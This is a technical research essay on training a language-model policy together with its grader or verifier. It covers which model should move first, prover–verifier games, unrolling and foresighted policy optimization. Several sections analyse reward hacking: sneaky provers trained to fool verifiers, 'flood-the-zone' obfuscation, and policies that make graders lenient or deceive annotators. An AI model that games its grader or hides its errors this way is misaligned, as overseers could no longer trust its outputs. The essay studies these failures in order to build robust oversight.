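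The best evidence that co-training can produce a reusable grader comes from Juneja and colleagues. They used their trained grader as the reward for a different model, Gemma-3-12B, which had not been part of the co-training. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when the reward was for correct final answers alone. On JEEBench, which contains problems of a kind absent from the training data, accuracy was 58.6% with the trained grader and 48.2% with the final-answer reward.

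These accuracies were measured at the end of training, so they don't show whether accuracy would have fallen in a longer run. Juneja and colleagues also report that their grader still misses errors where a solution applies a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, it accepted a solution that used a convergence test for alternating series on a series whose terms don't alternate. Further training against the frozen grader could well reward more such errors. A test for this should run for at least as long as the training the grader will be used for, and it should include problems where exploiting the known weakness would earn reward.

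## Deciding which model moves first

Under mild conditions a Stackelberg equilibrium exists whichever model leads, so its existence isn't a reason to choose one leader over the other. In a GAN the generator leads, because its minimisation is the outer problem and the discriminator's maximisation is the inner one. The generator commits to a distribution, and the discriminator then plays its best response. Developers who train a policy together with a grader may want the grader to lead instead, depending on what the policy can change and how they will use the grader after training.

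A GAN's generator would learn very little if the discriminator had to commit first. Let $m$ be the discriminator's highest rating. The generator's best reply is to produce only samples with that rating, which contributes $\log(1-m)$ to the objective. Real examples contribute at most $\log m$. The sum is largest at $m=1/2$, so the discriminator does best to rate every real example ½ and give no sample a higher rating. Every generator whose samples all get ½ then does equally well on the objective, including one that outputs the same real photograph every time.

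A generator that moves first, by contrast, does best by reproducing the real distribution. The same is true of a policy that learns from a discriminator and a set of demonstrations, so the GAN order suits it. That order may not suit a policy that has to convince a verifier.

### Eight possible orders for a prover and a verifier

Anil and colleagues analyzed each possible order of moves in their prover–verifier game. The verifier's loss is $-\log$ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's loss is $-\log$ of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", even when the correct answer is "no".

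The prover may fix its weights before the verifier, after it or at the same time. The problem (the input and its correct answer) may become known before, between or after these choices. For each of the eight possible orders, Anil and colleagues asked whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol.

| Order | Every good protocol is an equilibrium | Every equilibrium is a good protocol | Failure |
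|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both at once, then problem | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, then both at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
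| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier's weights are set after the problem is chosen. The verifier can then output the correct answer and ignore the prover, so it doesn't learn to check other problems. A grader that memorises the answers to its training problems fails in much the same way.

The coordination problem arises when both models choose at once. A verifier gains nothing by reading uninformative messages, and a prover gains nothing by sending informative ones that the verifier ignores, so neither can start a useful protocol alone. Anil and colleagues reduced this problem by first training the prover to solve the task itself, so that its early messages already had some connection to the answer.

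A verifier that moves first can commit to a complete and sound rule. The prover's best reply is then to send a valid proof whenever one exists, so the verifier's loss is zero. An incomplete or unsound rule leaves the verifier with a positive loss after the prover replies, so it can't be the verifier's best choice.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that this guarantee can fail without Anil and colleagues' restrictions on the two players, such as the requirement that the prover's message be deterministic. They prove a similar guarantee for a game in which the models exchange several messages and both losses depend on the worst problem instead of the average over all problems. Developers usually train on average loss, which can produce a verifier that a prover can fool on rare problems.

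### Why a prover that goes first hides information

If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to whatever the messages reveal. Let $q$ be the probability of "yes" that the verifier gives after reading a message. A verifier that minimises its log loss is calibrated on average, which means that its mean $q$ equals the share of problems whose correct answer is "yes". With balanced labels that share is ½, and the prover can't alter it. The prover's loss is the average of $-\log q$. Since $-\log$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

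$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q]\ \ge\ -\log\mathbb{E}[q]\ =\ \log 2\ \approx\ 0.69$$

with equality only if $q$ is always ½. The prover therefore does best when its messages tell the verifier nothing.

Suppose instead that the messages are informative enough for the verifier to give "yes" a probability of 0.9 on half the problems and 0.1 on the rest. The mean is still ½, but the prover's average loss is 1.20. If the prover always revealed the correct answer, its loss would be infinite, because $q$ would be zero whenever the answer was "no". Training therefore pushes the prover towards uninformative messages. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true.

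Like the prover, a GAN's generator does best when the other model can only guess. The generator can achieve this only by matching the real data, which is what its developers want, but a prover can achieve it by sending the same message every time.

The argument depends on the shape of the prover's payoff. If the reward is $q$, its average is 0.5 under every strategy, so the prover gains nothing by hiding or revealing information. A reward of $q^2$ would favour full disclosure, which earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0.25 for revealing nothing.

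A pass-or-fail verdict favours partial disclosure. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates this with a well-known example from economics. A judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely, and 30% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who reveals the whole truth wins 30% of cases. The prosecutor can instead commit to an investigation that reports guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. A defendant reported guilty is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts, and the prosecutor wins 60% of cases. A policy that moves first against a pass-or-fail grader has a similar incentive to make some of its wrong answers look like its right ones.

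### Attacking a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues tested their game on two tasks. In the simpler one, the input is 0 or 1, and the prover tries to make the verifier answer 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can send "1" only if the input is 1 and "0" only if the input is 0, so either message proves what the input is. Fourteen other messages are always available and prove nothing. The second task is the search for a blue plus sign. For comparison, they also trained verifiers with a collaborative prover, which always argued for the correct answer.

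They then froze each verifier and attacked it in two ways, by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. Every verifier still accepted all the true claims. On false claims, the verifiers from the prover–verifier game scored 1.0 against both attacks in the simpler task, and 1.0 and 0.99 in the plus-sign task. The verifiers from collaborative training scored 0.0 every time.

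Anil and colleagues sometimes call this measure precision and sometimes specificity. It must be specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. The plus-sign figures come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. These figures show that training can produce a robust verifier, but not how reliably it does so.

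The researchers didn't enforce the verifier-first order during training, because the gradients for a Stackelberg equilibrium take a lot of computation. Every verifier-first equilibrium in their game is also a Nash equilibrium, so they looked for a Nash equilibrium with ordinary alternating updates and used the attacks on the frozen verifier to check whether they had found a good one.

### Provers and verifiers that are language models

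In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the verifier-first game to language models at OpenAI. The task was grade-school mathematics with known answers. A single model from the GPT-4 family played either a helpful or a sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover earned reward for correct, convincing solutions, and the sneaky prover for wrong but convincing ones. The verifier was usually a much smaller model from the same family.

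In each round, the researchers first trained a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. They then froze the verifier and trained a fresh copy of the prover against it. The two models never trained on the same problems, so the verifier couldn't rely on memorised answers when it scored the prover's work.

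Verifiers from later rounds were harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with separately trained sneaky provers, using three different rewards. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

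A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one with as much computing power as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar verifier, although poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result.

The researchers also gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. When the researchers trained a prover for correctness alone, its solutions became harder to judge. But *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports that this prover solved more problems, about 80% compared with 60% for the helpful prover.

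The decoupled game tries to avoid this loss of accuracy by splitting the prover's work between a solver and a translator. The solver learns to find correct answers and then stays fixed, and training penalizes the translator for changing the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator, which sees the correct answer, argues for a wrong one. In an experiment with small, older models, the solver alone answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly, and the solver with its translator answered 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A single prover in the ordinary game answered 22.3% correctly.

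The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the split, because the single prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. The experiment also had no human judges, so it doesn't show that people find the translations easier to check.

### When the policy leads and the grader follows

Work on RLHF often uses the opposite order. Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy as the leader and the reward model as a follower that developers refit to the policy's outputs. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a 2026 survey, describes two other methods with the same order. If the grader is trained on labels, a policy that moves first can have an incentive to improve rather than to keep the grader uninformed, as the prover does.

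Suppose the grader's score is $r(x,y)=g(x,y)+b$, where $b$ is an intercept, a constant that training can adjust freely. The developers fit the grader by least squares to the true quality $U$ of the policy's own outputs. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to $b$ is zero:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\tfrac12\,(g+b-U)^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r-U\,]=0$$

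The grader may misjudge individual outputs, but its errors average to zero over everything the policy produces, so the policy's average score equals the average true quality of its outputs. A policy that moves first and is trained to account for the grader's refit can raise its average score only by giving better answers.

For example, a policy might give answers of quality 0.8 and 0.4 equally often to a grader that can't tell them apart. After fitting, the grader scores both 0.6. If the policy gave only the better answers, the next refit would raise their score to 0.8. Training that accounts for the refit would therefore favour the better answers, even though the grader can't distinguish them from the worse ones. Because both kinds currently score 0.6, training on the current scores alone would favour neither.

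Biased labels break this equality, because the grader learns to reproduce the average label instead of the average quality. If annotators add 0.3 for a confident tone, confident answers of quality 0.5 score 0.8, higher than plain answers of quality 0.7. Refitting the grader on the same kind of label won't correct this.

If the regularisation penalty covers the intercept $b$, the average error is no longer guaranteed to be zero. A penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}b^2$ makes it $-\lambda b$, so a policy can gain by producing outputs that push the intercept below zero. Developers can avoid this by penalising only the other weights.

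Stale data also break it. Suppose only a fifth of the grader's training examples come from the current policy. The grader's errors then average to zero over the whole mixture, so if it underrates the old outputs by 0.1 on average, it overrates the current ones by 0.4. Developers who want to keep old examples can train on the full mixture and then reset the intercept using only outputs from the current policy.

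Graders that learn from comparisons need more care because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the average score is arbitrary. Kirchner and colleagues fix the constant by adding a term that pulls scores towards zero. If all the comparisons were between outputs of the current policy, that term would make the average score zero however good the outputs were, and a policy that moved first would gain nothing by improving. Comparing the policy's outputs with a fixed set of reference answers anchors the scores, although it doesn't give the exact equality that least squares provides.

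### What the policy can change

Both arguments rely on the fact that a grader fitted to the leader's own outputs gets the average right. In the prover-first game, that average is the share of problems whose correct answer is "yes", which the prover can't change. The prover can change only how much the verifier's estimates vary from problem to problem, and the prover's log loss penalises that variation. A policy that chooses its own answers can raise the average by being right more often.

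Which model should move first therefore depends on whether the policy can change how often it is right or only what it reveals. In the decoupled game, the solver has already fixed the answer, so the translator can change only what it reveals, and its verifier should move first.

Most language-model policies can do both, because they choose an answer and also how to present it, so the shape of the reward matters again. Suppose one policy is right 70% of the time and its solutions give the verifier no clue about which ones are right. Another is right 80% of the time, and the verifier gives a probability of 0.98 to four-fifths of its solutions and 0.08 to the rest. If the reward is $\log q$, the weaker policy averages −0.36 and the stronger one −0.52, so a policy that leads does better by being less accurate and harder to check. If the reward is $q$, the stronger policy averages 0.80 and the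 weaker one 0.70. Developers who let the policy lead should therefore reward it with the verifier's probability rather than its logarithm.

Average score equals average quality only for outputs of the policy that supplied the data. This equality may fail if the developers reuse the grader after co-training, so a grader meant for reuse should move first.

### How update frequency sets the order

Developers often decide which model moves first without intending to, by choosing how far to train each model before updating the other. Garrido-Merchán treats the slowly changing model as the leader and the quickly changing one as the follower. In each round of Kirchner and colleagues' training, the verifier stays fixed while the prover takes thousands of steps towards its best reply, so the verifier leads. If developers instead refit a grader almost to convergence after every small policy update,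 the policy leads.

Iterated RLHF has elements of both orders, since developers train the policy at length against a fixed grader and then refit the grader to the policy. This may explain why researchers disagree about which model moves first. Unlike Gauthier and colleagues, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) makes the provider of the reward model the leader and the language model the follower.

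Learning rates can have a similar effect. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model play leader and follower, and the follower's learning rate is 2.5 times the leader's. The follower also reads the leader's response before writing its own, so the order doesn't depend on the learning rates alone. Developers can check whether a follower is close to a best reply by pausing the leader and training the follower further. If the follower's loss falls a long way, it wasn't close.

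A slower model is fully a leader only if its updates account for the follower's reaction. In a GAN, the generator's updates do this automatically when the discriminator is at its optimum. A small change in the discriminator then has almost no effect on the objective the two models share, so the generator can treat the discriminator as fixed. A policy and a label-trained grader have different objectives, so the grader's reaction adds a term to the policy's gradient that ordinary training leaves out.

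Anil and colleagues' simpler task shows how much difference this can make. They updated the verifier five times for each prover update, which by timing alone would make the prover the leader and the verifier the follower. Training still reached the good protocol, because each prover update treated the verifier as fixed.

To see why, suppose the prover sends a proof half the time, whether the input is 0 or 1. The verifier is then nearly certain of the answer when it sees a proof, and gives "yes" a probability of ½ when it sees a message that proves nothing. If the verifier stays fixed, sending a proof more often when the input is 1 lowers the prover's loss at a rate of 0.69 per unit of probability. But if the verifier adapts to this change, it gives "yes" a lower probability when it sees a message without proof, which raises the prover's loss at a rate of 1. When the prover's training accounts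 for this reaction, the net effect of sending more proofs is to raise its loss at a rate of 0.31, so the prover learns to withhold them.

Anil and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally in the task. With a fast verifier, a prover without foresight learns to send a proof whenever the input is 1, while a prover with foresight ends up sending only messages that prove nothing. Foresight can therefore help a policy whose average score follows its true quality, but it does harm in a game where the prover can only reveal or conceal.

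Hammond and Adam-Day propose making the verifier lead by updating the prover faster and adding the response term to the verifier's updates instead. They did not use this method in their experiments, so their results don't show whether it helps language models in practice.

### A debate in which the prover goes first

A prover can safely go first if the rules tie its reward to being right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol designed for this order. A prover answers a yes-or-no question and breaks its argument into subclaims. An estimator then gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover picks one subclaim, states whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. The prover earns reward if the estimator's next probabilities differ from the earlier estimate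 in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the new probabilities.

The protocol addresses a weakness of earlier forms of debate, in which a dishonest debater could hide a flaw where neither side could find it. A debater might claim, for example, that a large number is prime because none of several ranges contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding the range that contains a factor may be infeasible. The estimator doesn't need to find that range. If one of $q$ subclaims is false and neither model knows which, the estimator can give each a $1/q$ chance of being false, and the prover can gain very little from such a small error.

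The prover has to move first because a good estimator depends on the particular prover. An honest prover can commit to its strategy in advance because that strategy works against any estimator, however much computation the estimator uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a good estimator by adjusting its probabilities until the prover can't distinguish them from the truth, which is possible only once the prover is fixed. The construction needs access to the true answers, so it proves that a suitable estimator exists but can't serve as a training method.

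Against such an estimator, the prover's average reward is at most

$$\frac{P(\text{prover is right})}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where $d$ is the depth of the debate, $\eta$ is a small error and $\rho$ limits how strongly errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. This prover chooses which answer to defend, so it can raise the limit by being right more often. Anil and colleagues' prover had no such choice, because it had to argue for "yes" every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover is almost always right in every approximate prover-first equilibrium, provided that it can answer the subclaims and that the argument doesn't depend too delicately on any of them.

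The work is theoretical, and its July 2026 version corrects an error in the earlier definition of $\rho$. The training signal could be weak. When a conclusion depends on what most studies find, and two-thirds of them support it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that $\rho=4$. In a debate of depth 3, the theorem then guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/256.

Because the debate is zero-sum, the prover's updates would not need a response term as long as the estimator stayed close to its best reply. To keep it close, developers would have to train the estimator extensively between prover updates.

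## Letting the policy anticipate the grader's next update

In ordinary co-training, each policy update treats the grader's weights as fixed, even though the developers will soon refit the grader to the outputs that this update makes more common. The developers could instead work out how the grader will change and include that change in the policy's gradient. GAN researchers tried this first, with a method called unrolling.

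### How unrolling works

Before each generator update, Metz and colleagues copy the discriminator and train the copy for $K$ steps against the current generator. If the real discriminator has weights $\theta_D$ and the generator has weights $\theta_G$, the copy starts at $\theta_D^0=\theta_D$ and moves by

$$\theta_D^{k+1}=\theta_D^k+\eta\,\frac{\partial f(\theta_G,\theta_D^k)}{\partial\theta_D^k}$$

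where $f$ is the GAN objective, which the discriminator maximises, and $\eta$ is the step size. The generator then minimises a surrogate objective, its loss against the trained copy:

$$f_K(\theta_G,\theta_D)=f\big(\theta_G,\ \theta_D^K(\theta_G,\theta_D)\big)$$

With $K=0$, this is ordinary GAN training. As $K$ grows, the copy approaches the discriminator's best response, and the generator's objective approaches that of a Stackelberg leader. After the generator's update, the real discriminator takes one ordinary step from its own weights, and the copy is no longer needed.

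The copy's final weights depend on the generator, because every simulated step used the generator's samples. The gradient of the surrogate therefore has two parts:

$$\frac{df_K}{d\theta_G}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_G}}_{\text{direct term}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}}_{\text{response term}}$$

The direct term is the effect of changing the generator while the copy is held fixed. The response term is the effect that comes through the copy, because changing the generator also changes what the copy learns. For example, if the generator concentrates its samples in one place, the discriminator learns to rate that place lower, and the response term penalizes the generator for this in advance. Computing the response term requires backpropagation through all $K$ simulated steps.

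Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested a similar-looking approach, training the real discriminator for several steps between generator updates. Metz and colleagues point out that this supplies only the direct term. The generator trains against a better discriminator, but its gradient is still computed as if the discriminator won't react.

### One simulated step on a small example

The function $f=-x^2+5xy-y^2$, where one player picks $x$ to minimise and the other picks $y$ to maximise, shows how much lookahead is enough. A leader that foresees the full reply stays at $x=0$, and a leader that expects no reply leaves. Starting from $y=0$, the slope in $y$ is $5x$, so one simulated step of size $\eta$ moves the follower to $y=5\eta x$. Substituting this gives the leader's surrogate objective:

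$$f_1=(25\eta-25\eta^2-1)\,x^2$$

A step of size 0.1 turns the leader's curve into $+1.25x^2$, so the leader stays at zero. A step of size 0.01 gives about $-0.75x^2$, so the leader still moves away from zero. A single step has to be larger than about 0.042 to keep the leader there, although five steps of size 0.01 also work.

The two terms of the gradient can be computed separately. At $x=1$, a positive total means that gradient descent moves $x$ back towards zero:

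| Follower's reply | $y$ | Direct term | Response term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| One step of 0.01 | 0.05 | −1.75 | 0.245 | −1.505 |
| One step of 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| One step of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Best response | 2.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |

If the follower actually takes a step of 0.05 before the leader moves, the leader has only the direct term, −0.75, and moves further from zero. If the leader instead simulates that step and includes the response term, it moves back toward zero. With follower steps of 0.01, the leader needs nine steps to turn back using the direct term alone, and five using both terms.

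### What unrolling did for GANs

Metz and colleagues first tried the method on data in eight tight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator of an ordinary GAN moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time. With ten unrolling steps, the generator quickly spread over all eight and settled there.

They then blocked the response term on the same task, so that the generator still faced the trained copy but used only the direct term. At first this made no difference, and training became stable at three simulated steps with or without the response term. They suspected this was because the discriminator stayed close to its optimum on such an easy problem. When they let the generator take five steps for each discriminator step, training needed five simulated steps with the response term and ten without it. The small example above gives almost the same numbers by coincidence,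 but in both cases the response term matters because the follower lags behind.

A larger test used images made of three handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. The researchers generated 25,600 images from each model and counted the combinations that appeared:

| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
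|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 30.6 | 65.4 | 236.4 | 327.2 |
| One half | 628.0 | 523.6 | 732.0 | 817.4 |

The networks were deliberately small, because GANs of a reasonable size covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. Metz and colleagues suggest that unrolling effectively gives a weak discriminator more capacity. But in a separate test of how well generators reproduced a range of colours, a single unrolling step produced a worse match than no unrolling for all three network sizes, possibly because it introduced oscillations.

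The benefit of unrolling may not be visible in the samples. On CIFAR-10, samples from models with zero, one, five and ten unrolling steps looked about equally good. But when the researchers searched each model for its closest match to given training images, the ten-step model had the best match for 61% of the images and the ordinary GAN for fewer than 1%.

Later comparisons were less favourable to unrolling. *VEEGAN* (2017) repeats the three-digit test with a standard discriminator and reports 48.7 combinations with unrolling and 99 with an ordinary GAN. The unrolled GAN also found none of the ten clusters in a 1,200-dimensional synthetic dataset. It ran a few orders of magnitude slower than the other methods on the synthetic tasks.

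*PacGAN* (2017) uses no lookahead and instead has the discriminator judge two to four samples together. With the quarter-size discriminator, its generator produced between 484.5 and 667.4 combinations. Differences in training may explain some of its lead over the lookahead method, because the ordinary GAN in those experiments produced 78.5 combinations, compared with 30.6 for Metz and colleagues' ordinary GAN. With the half-size discriminator, the two methods did about equally well.

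### Why full retraining replaces lookahead only in a zero-sum game

When the follower in the small example plays its best response, the response term is zero. This holds for zero-sum games in general, by John Danskin's 1967 theorem. The response term has the slope of the shared objective in the follower's weights as a factor, and that slope is zero once the follower has maximised the objective. GAN developers who train the discriminator to its optimum before every generator update therefore gain nothing from the response term.

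The argument fails for a label-trained grader. The policy's objective $J(\theta,\phi)$ is its average score minus the KL penalty, and the grader's loss is $L(\theta,\phi)$, where $\theta$ is the policy's weights and $\phi$ is the grader's. Full retraining makes the slope of $L$ in $\phi$ zero, but the response term contains the slope of $J$ in $\phi$, which generally isn't zero. For example, raising the grader's intercept by 0.1 raises every score by 0.1, and therefore raises $J$ by 0.1.

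The grader in the earlier example can't tell answers of quality 0.8 from answers of quality 0.4 and scores both 0.6. The preference for the better answer comes entirely from the response term, however long the developers retrain the grader.

A discriminator trained on a teacher's answers behaves like the one in a GAN, even if its loss isn't exactly the opposite of the policy's reward. Its optimal score for an answer depends on the policy $\pi$ through the term $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, so a slight change in the policy lowers each score by the change in $\log\pi(y\mid x)$. These changes average to zero over the policy's own answers because probabilities sum to one. Developers who use such a discriminator can therefore train it longer instead of simulating its reaction. Those who train the grader on labels need another way to obtain the response term.

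### The effective reward

Gauthier and colleagues derive that term for iterated RLHF. They let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the grader's weights after a full refit to the policy's outputs, and they differentiate the policy's objective $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$:

$$\nabla_\theta F^\top=\nabla_\theta J^\top-(\nabla_\phi J)^\top\big[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L\big]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L$$

The first part is the usual policy gradient. In the second, $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L$ describes how a change in the policy alters the grader's training gradient. The inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the grader's loss) converts that change into a change in the fitted weights, and $\nabla_\phi J$ converts the change in weights into a change in the policy's average score.

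Since sampled text doesn't allow backpropagation, Gauthier and colleagues use influence functions, a tool from statistics. The influence of an output is the direction in which the grader's fitted weights would move if that output counted slightly more in the training data:

$$\mathcal{I}(x,y)=-\big[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L\big]^{-1}\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

where $\ell$ is the grader's loss on that output. Let $\bar g$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the grader's weights, averaged over the policy's outputs. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the full gradient equals an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward,

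$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\bar g\cdot\mathcal{I}(x,y)$$

which they call the effective reward. The added part is positive if training the grader on the output would raise the policy's average score.

The grader that gives every answer the same score has only one weight, which is that score. The Hessian is 1, and an answer's influence is its true quality $U$ minus its score. The effective reward is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 for the better answer and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for the worse one, even though the grader scores them the same.

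The same calculation works for any grader that is linear in its weights, has an unpenalised intercept and minimises squared error on the current policy's outputs. Suppose $r=w\cdot h(x,y)$, where one component of the feature vector $h$ is always 1. Then $\bar g$ is the average of $h$, the Hessian is the average of $hh^\top$, and multiplying the inverse Hessian by $\bar g$ gives a vector with 1 in the constant component and 0 elsewhere. The added part is therefore $U-r$, and the effective reward is $U$.

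So for these graders, perfect foresight is the same as replacing the score with a correct label for every output. Developers train graders because they can't afford that many labels. A practical method therefore has to estimate the grader's error on new outputs, and its value depends on how accurate those estimates are.

### Alignment collapse and three forms of correction

When training omits the response term, the result can be what Gauthier and colleagues call "alignment collapse". The policy moves towards outputs that the grader overrates. Retraining corrects some of these scores, but by then the policy has moved towards other outputs that the grader misjudges, and the process repeats. Collapse is not inevitable, though. Wolf and colleagues also retrained their graders without letting the policy anticipate the updates, and their policies generally hacked less from round to round.

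Foresighted policy optimization (FPO), the remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, adds a correction to each output's score, multiplied by a strength $\gamma$. For a grader trained on individual ratings, it has three forms:

| Form | Correction | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\bar g\cdot\mathcal{I}(x,y)$ | The inverse Hessian and the output's true quality |
| Relaxed | $-(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$ | The output's true quality |
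| Lookahead | $r_{\phi_t}(x,y)-r_{\phi_{t-1}}(x,y)$ | Two successive versions of the grader |

The relaxed form replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and uses the grader's current weights instead of fully refitted ones. It also replaces $\bar g$ with the gradient of the output's score, so it counts only how training on an output would change that output's own score. The correction lowers the reward for overrated outputs and raises it for underrated ones. If $\gamma\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$ equals 1, the corrected score is exactly $U$, and a larger value overshoots $U$.

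The lookahead form does not need $U$. A gradient step on an output changes its score by roughly the step size times the relaxed correction, so the change in score between two versions of the grader gives some information about the grader's error. Despite its name, this form uses the last update, on the assumption that the next will change scores in the same way. It also applies the formula to new outputs, although the derivation covers only the output on which the grader trained.

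For a grader trained on comparisons, the error is its predicted probability that one answer beats another, minus the true probability. The relaxed form takes the true probability from whoever supplies the labels. The lookahead form estimates the error from the latest change in the gap between the two answers' scores.

### The experiment with Llama

Gauthier and colleagues tested both practical forms on a policy that started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. A separate, frozen copy of the same model served as the preference oracle in place of human annotators. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt. Ordinary training selected the answer with the highest score, while FPO selected the one with the highest corrected score. The policy then learned to imitate the selected answer, and the grader learned from the oracle's preference between that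 answer and a reference answer.

After training, a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO and ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead FPO and ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| Relaxed FPO and lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 |

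The relaxed form did much better than ordinary training, but its gain isn't due to foresight alone. It used the oracle's preferences for all eight candidates directly in choosing one, while ordinary training used the oracle's preference only for the candidate it had already selected. The relaxed form thus had eight times as many judgements. A fairer comparison would give ordinary training the same number, or select candidates by the oracle's preferences with no grader at all.

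The oracle rated an answer by how predictable its text was under the frozen model, which was also the policy's starting point. Using the oracle to help select answers may therefore have kept the policy close to that starting point, much as a KL penalty would. Gauthier and colleagues compared the three trained policies only with one another, so we can't tell whether any of them became more truthful than the original model.

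The lookahead form tests foresight better because it didn't use the oracle to choose among candidates, but its result is much weaker. It won 30% of the comparisons, lost 25% and tied 46%. The reported $p$-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test that leaves out the ties, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. Each method had a single training run, so the test doesn't account for differences between runs.

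Some evidence suggests that the lookahead estimate works as intended. It agreed with the oracle in about 93% of cases on whether the grader was overconfident or underconfident in an answer, and it changed which candidate the policy learned from in 224 of the 500 rounds, but its average effect on the answers was small.

### Could foresight teach the grader to be lenient?

The effective reward favours any output that would raise the policy's average score once the grader has trained on it. An output can do this by being good or by making the grader more lenient towards other outputs, which can happen even if every label is correct.

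Suppose a grader has one weight, $w$, and scores an answer by multiplying $w$ by the number of sources the answer cites. Half of the questions are easy, and the policy's answers to them cite one source and have a quality of 1. On the hard questions, the policy can either cite two sources and achieve a quality of 0.2, or cite one source and achieve a quality of 0.1.

| Answer to hard questions | Fitted $w$ | Average score | Average true quality |
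|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| One source | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A policy without foresight that currently cites two sources keeps doing so, because an answer with two sources scores 0.56 and an answer with one scores 0.28. But training on the labels for two-source answers also leads the grader to give sources little weight, which lowers the scores of the easy answers. With this effect included, the effective reward is about 0.13 for two sources and 0.17 for one, so a foresighted policy switches to citing one source, even though that answer is worse.

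The relaxed form leaves out effects on other outputs, but it can produce the same error because it corrects some answers more than others. With $\gamma=0.25$, it lowers the two-source answer's score to 0.20, which is that answer's true quality, but lowers the one-source answer's score only to 0.235.

Giving the grader a free intercept removes the incentive in this example. The policy's average score then equals the average label on its own outputs, as explained under the choice of leader. That average is 0.60 with two sources and 0.55 with one. The policy can still influence what the grader learns, but it can raise its average score only by producing outputs with better labels.

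Outputs that earn higher labels are better only if the annotators are right. Suppose the annotators would give an eloquent wrong answer 0.9, while the current grader gives it 0.3, and both would give a correct answer 0.7. A policy without foresight has no reason to try the wrong answer until the grader learns the annotators' mistake. With foresight and a linear grader that has a free intercept, the effective reward of the wrong answer is already 0.9, so the policy would start fooling the annotators sooner.

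Labels therefore prevent the policy from gaining through the grader's leniency if they match true quality on all the outputs the policy might produce and the grader's errors average to zero over the outputs the policy currently produces. A grader trained on comparisons doesn't satisfy the second condition exactly.

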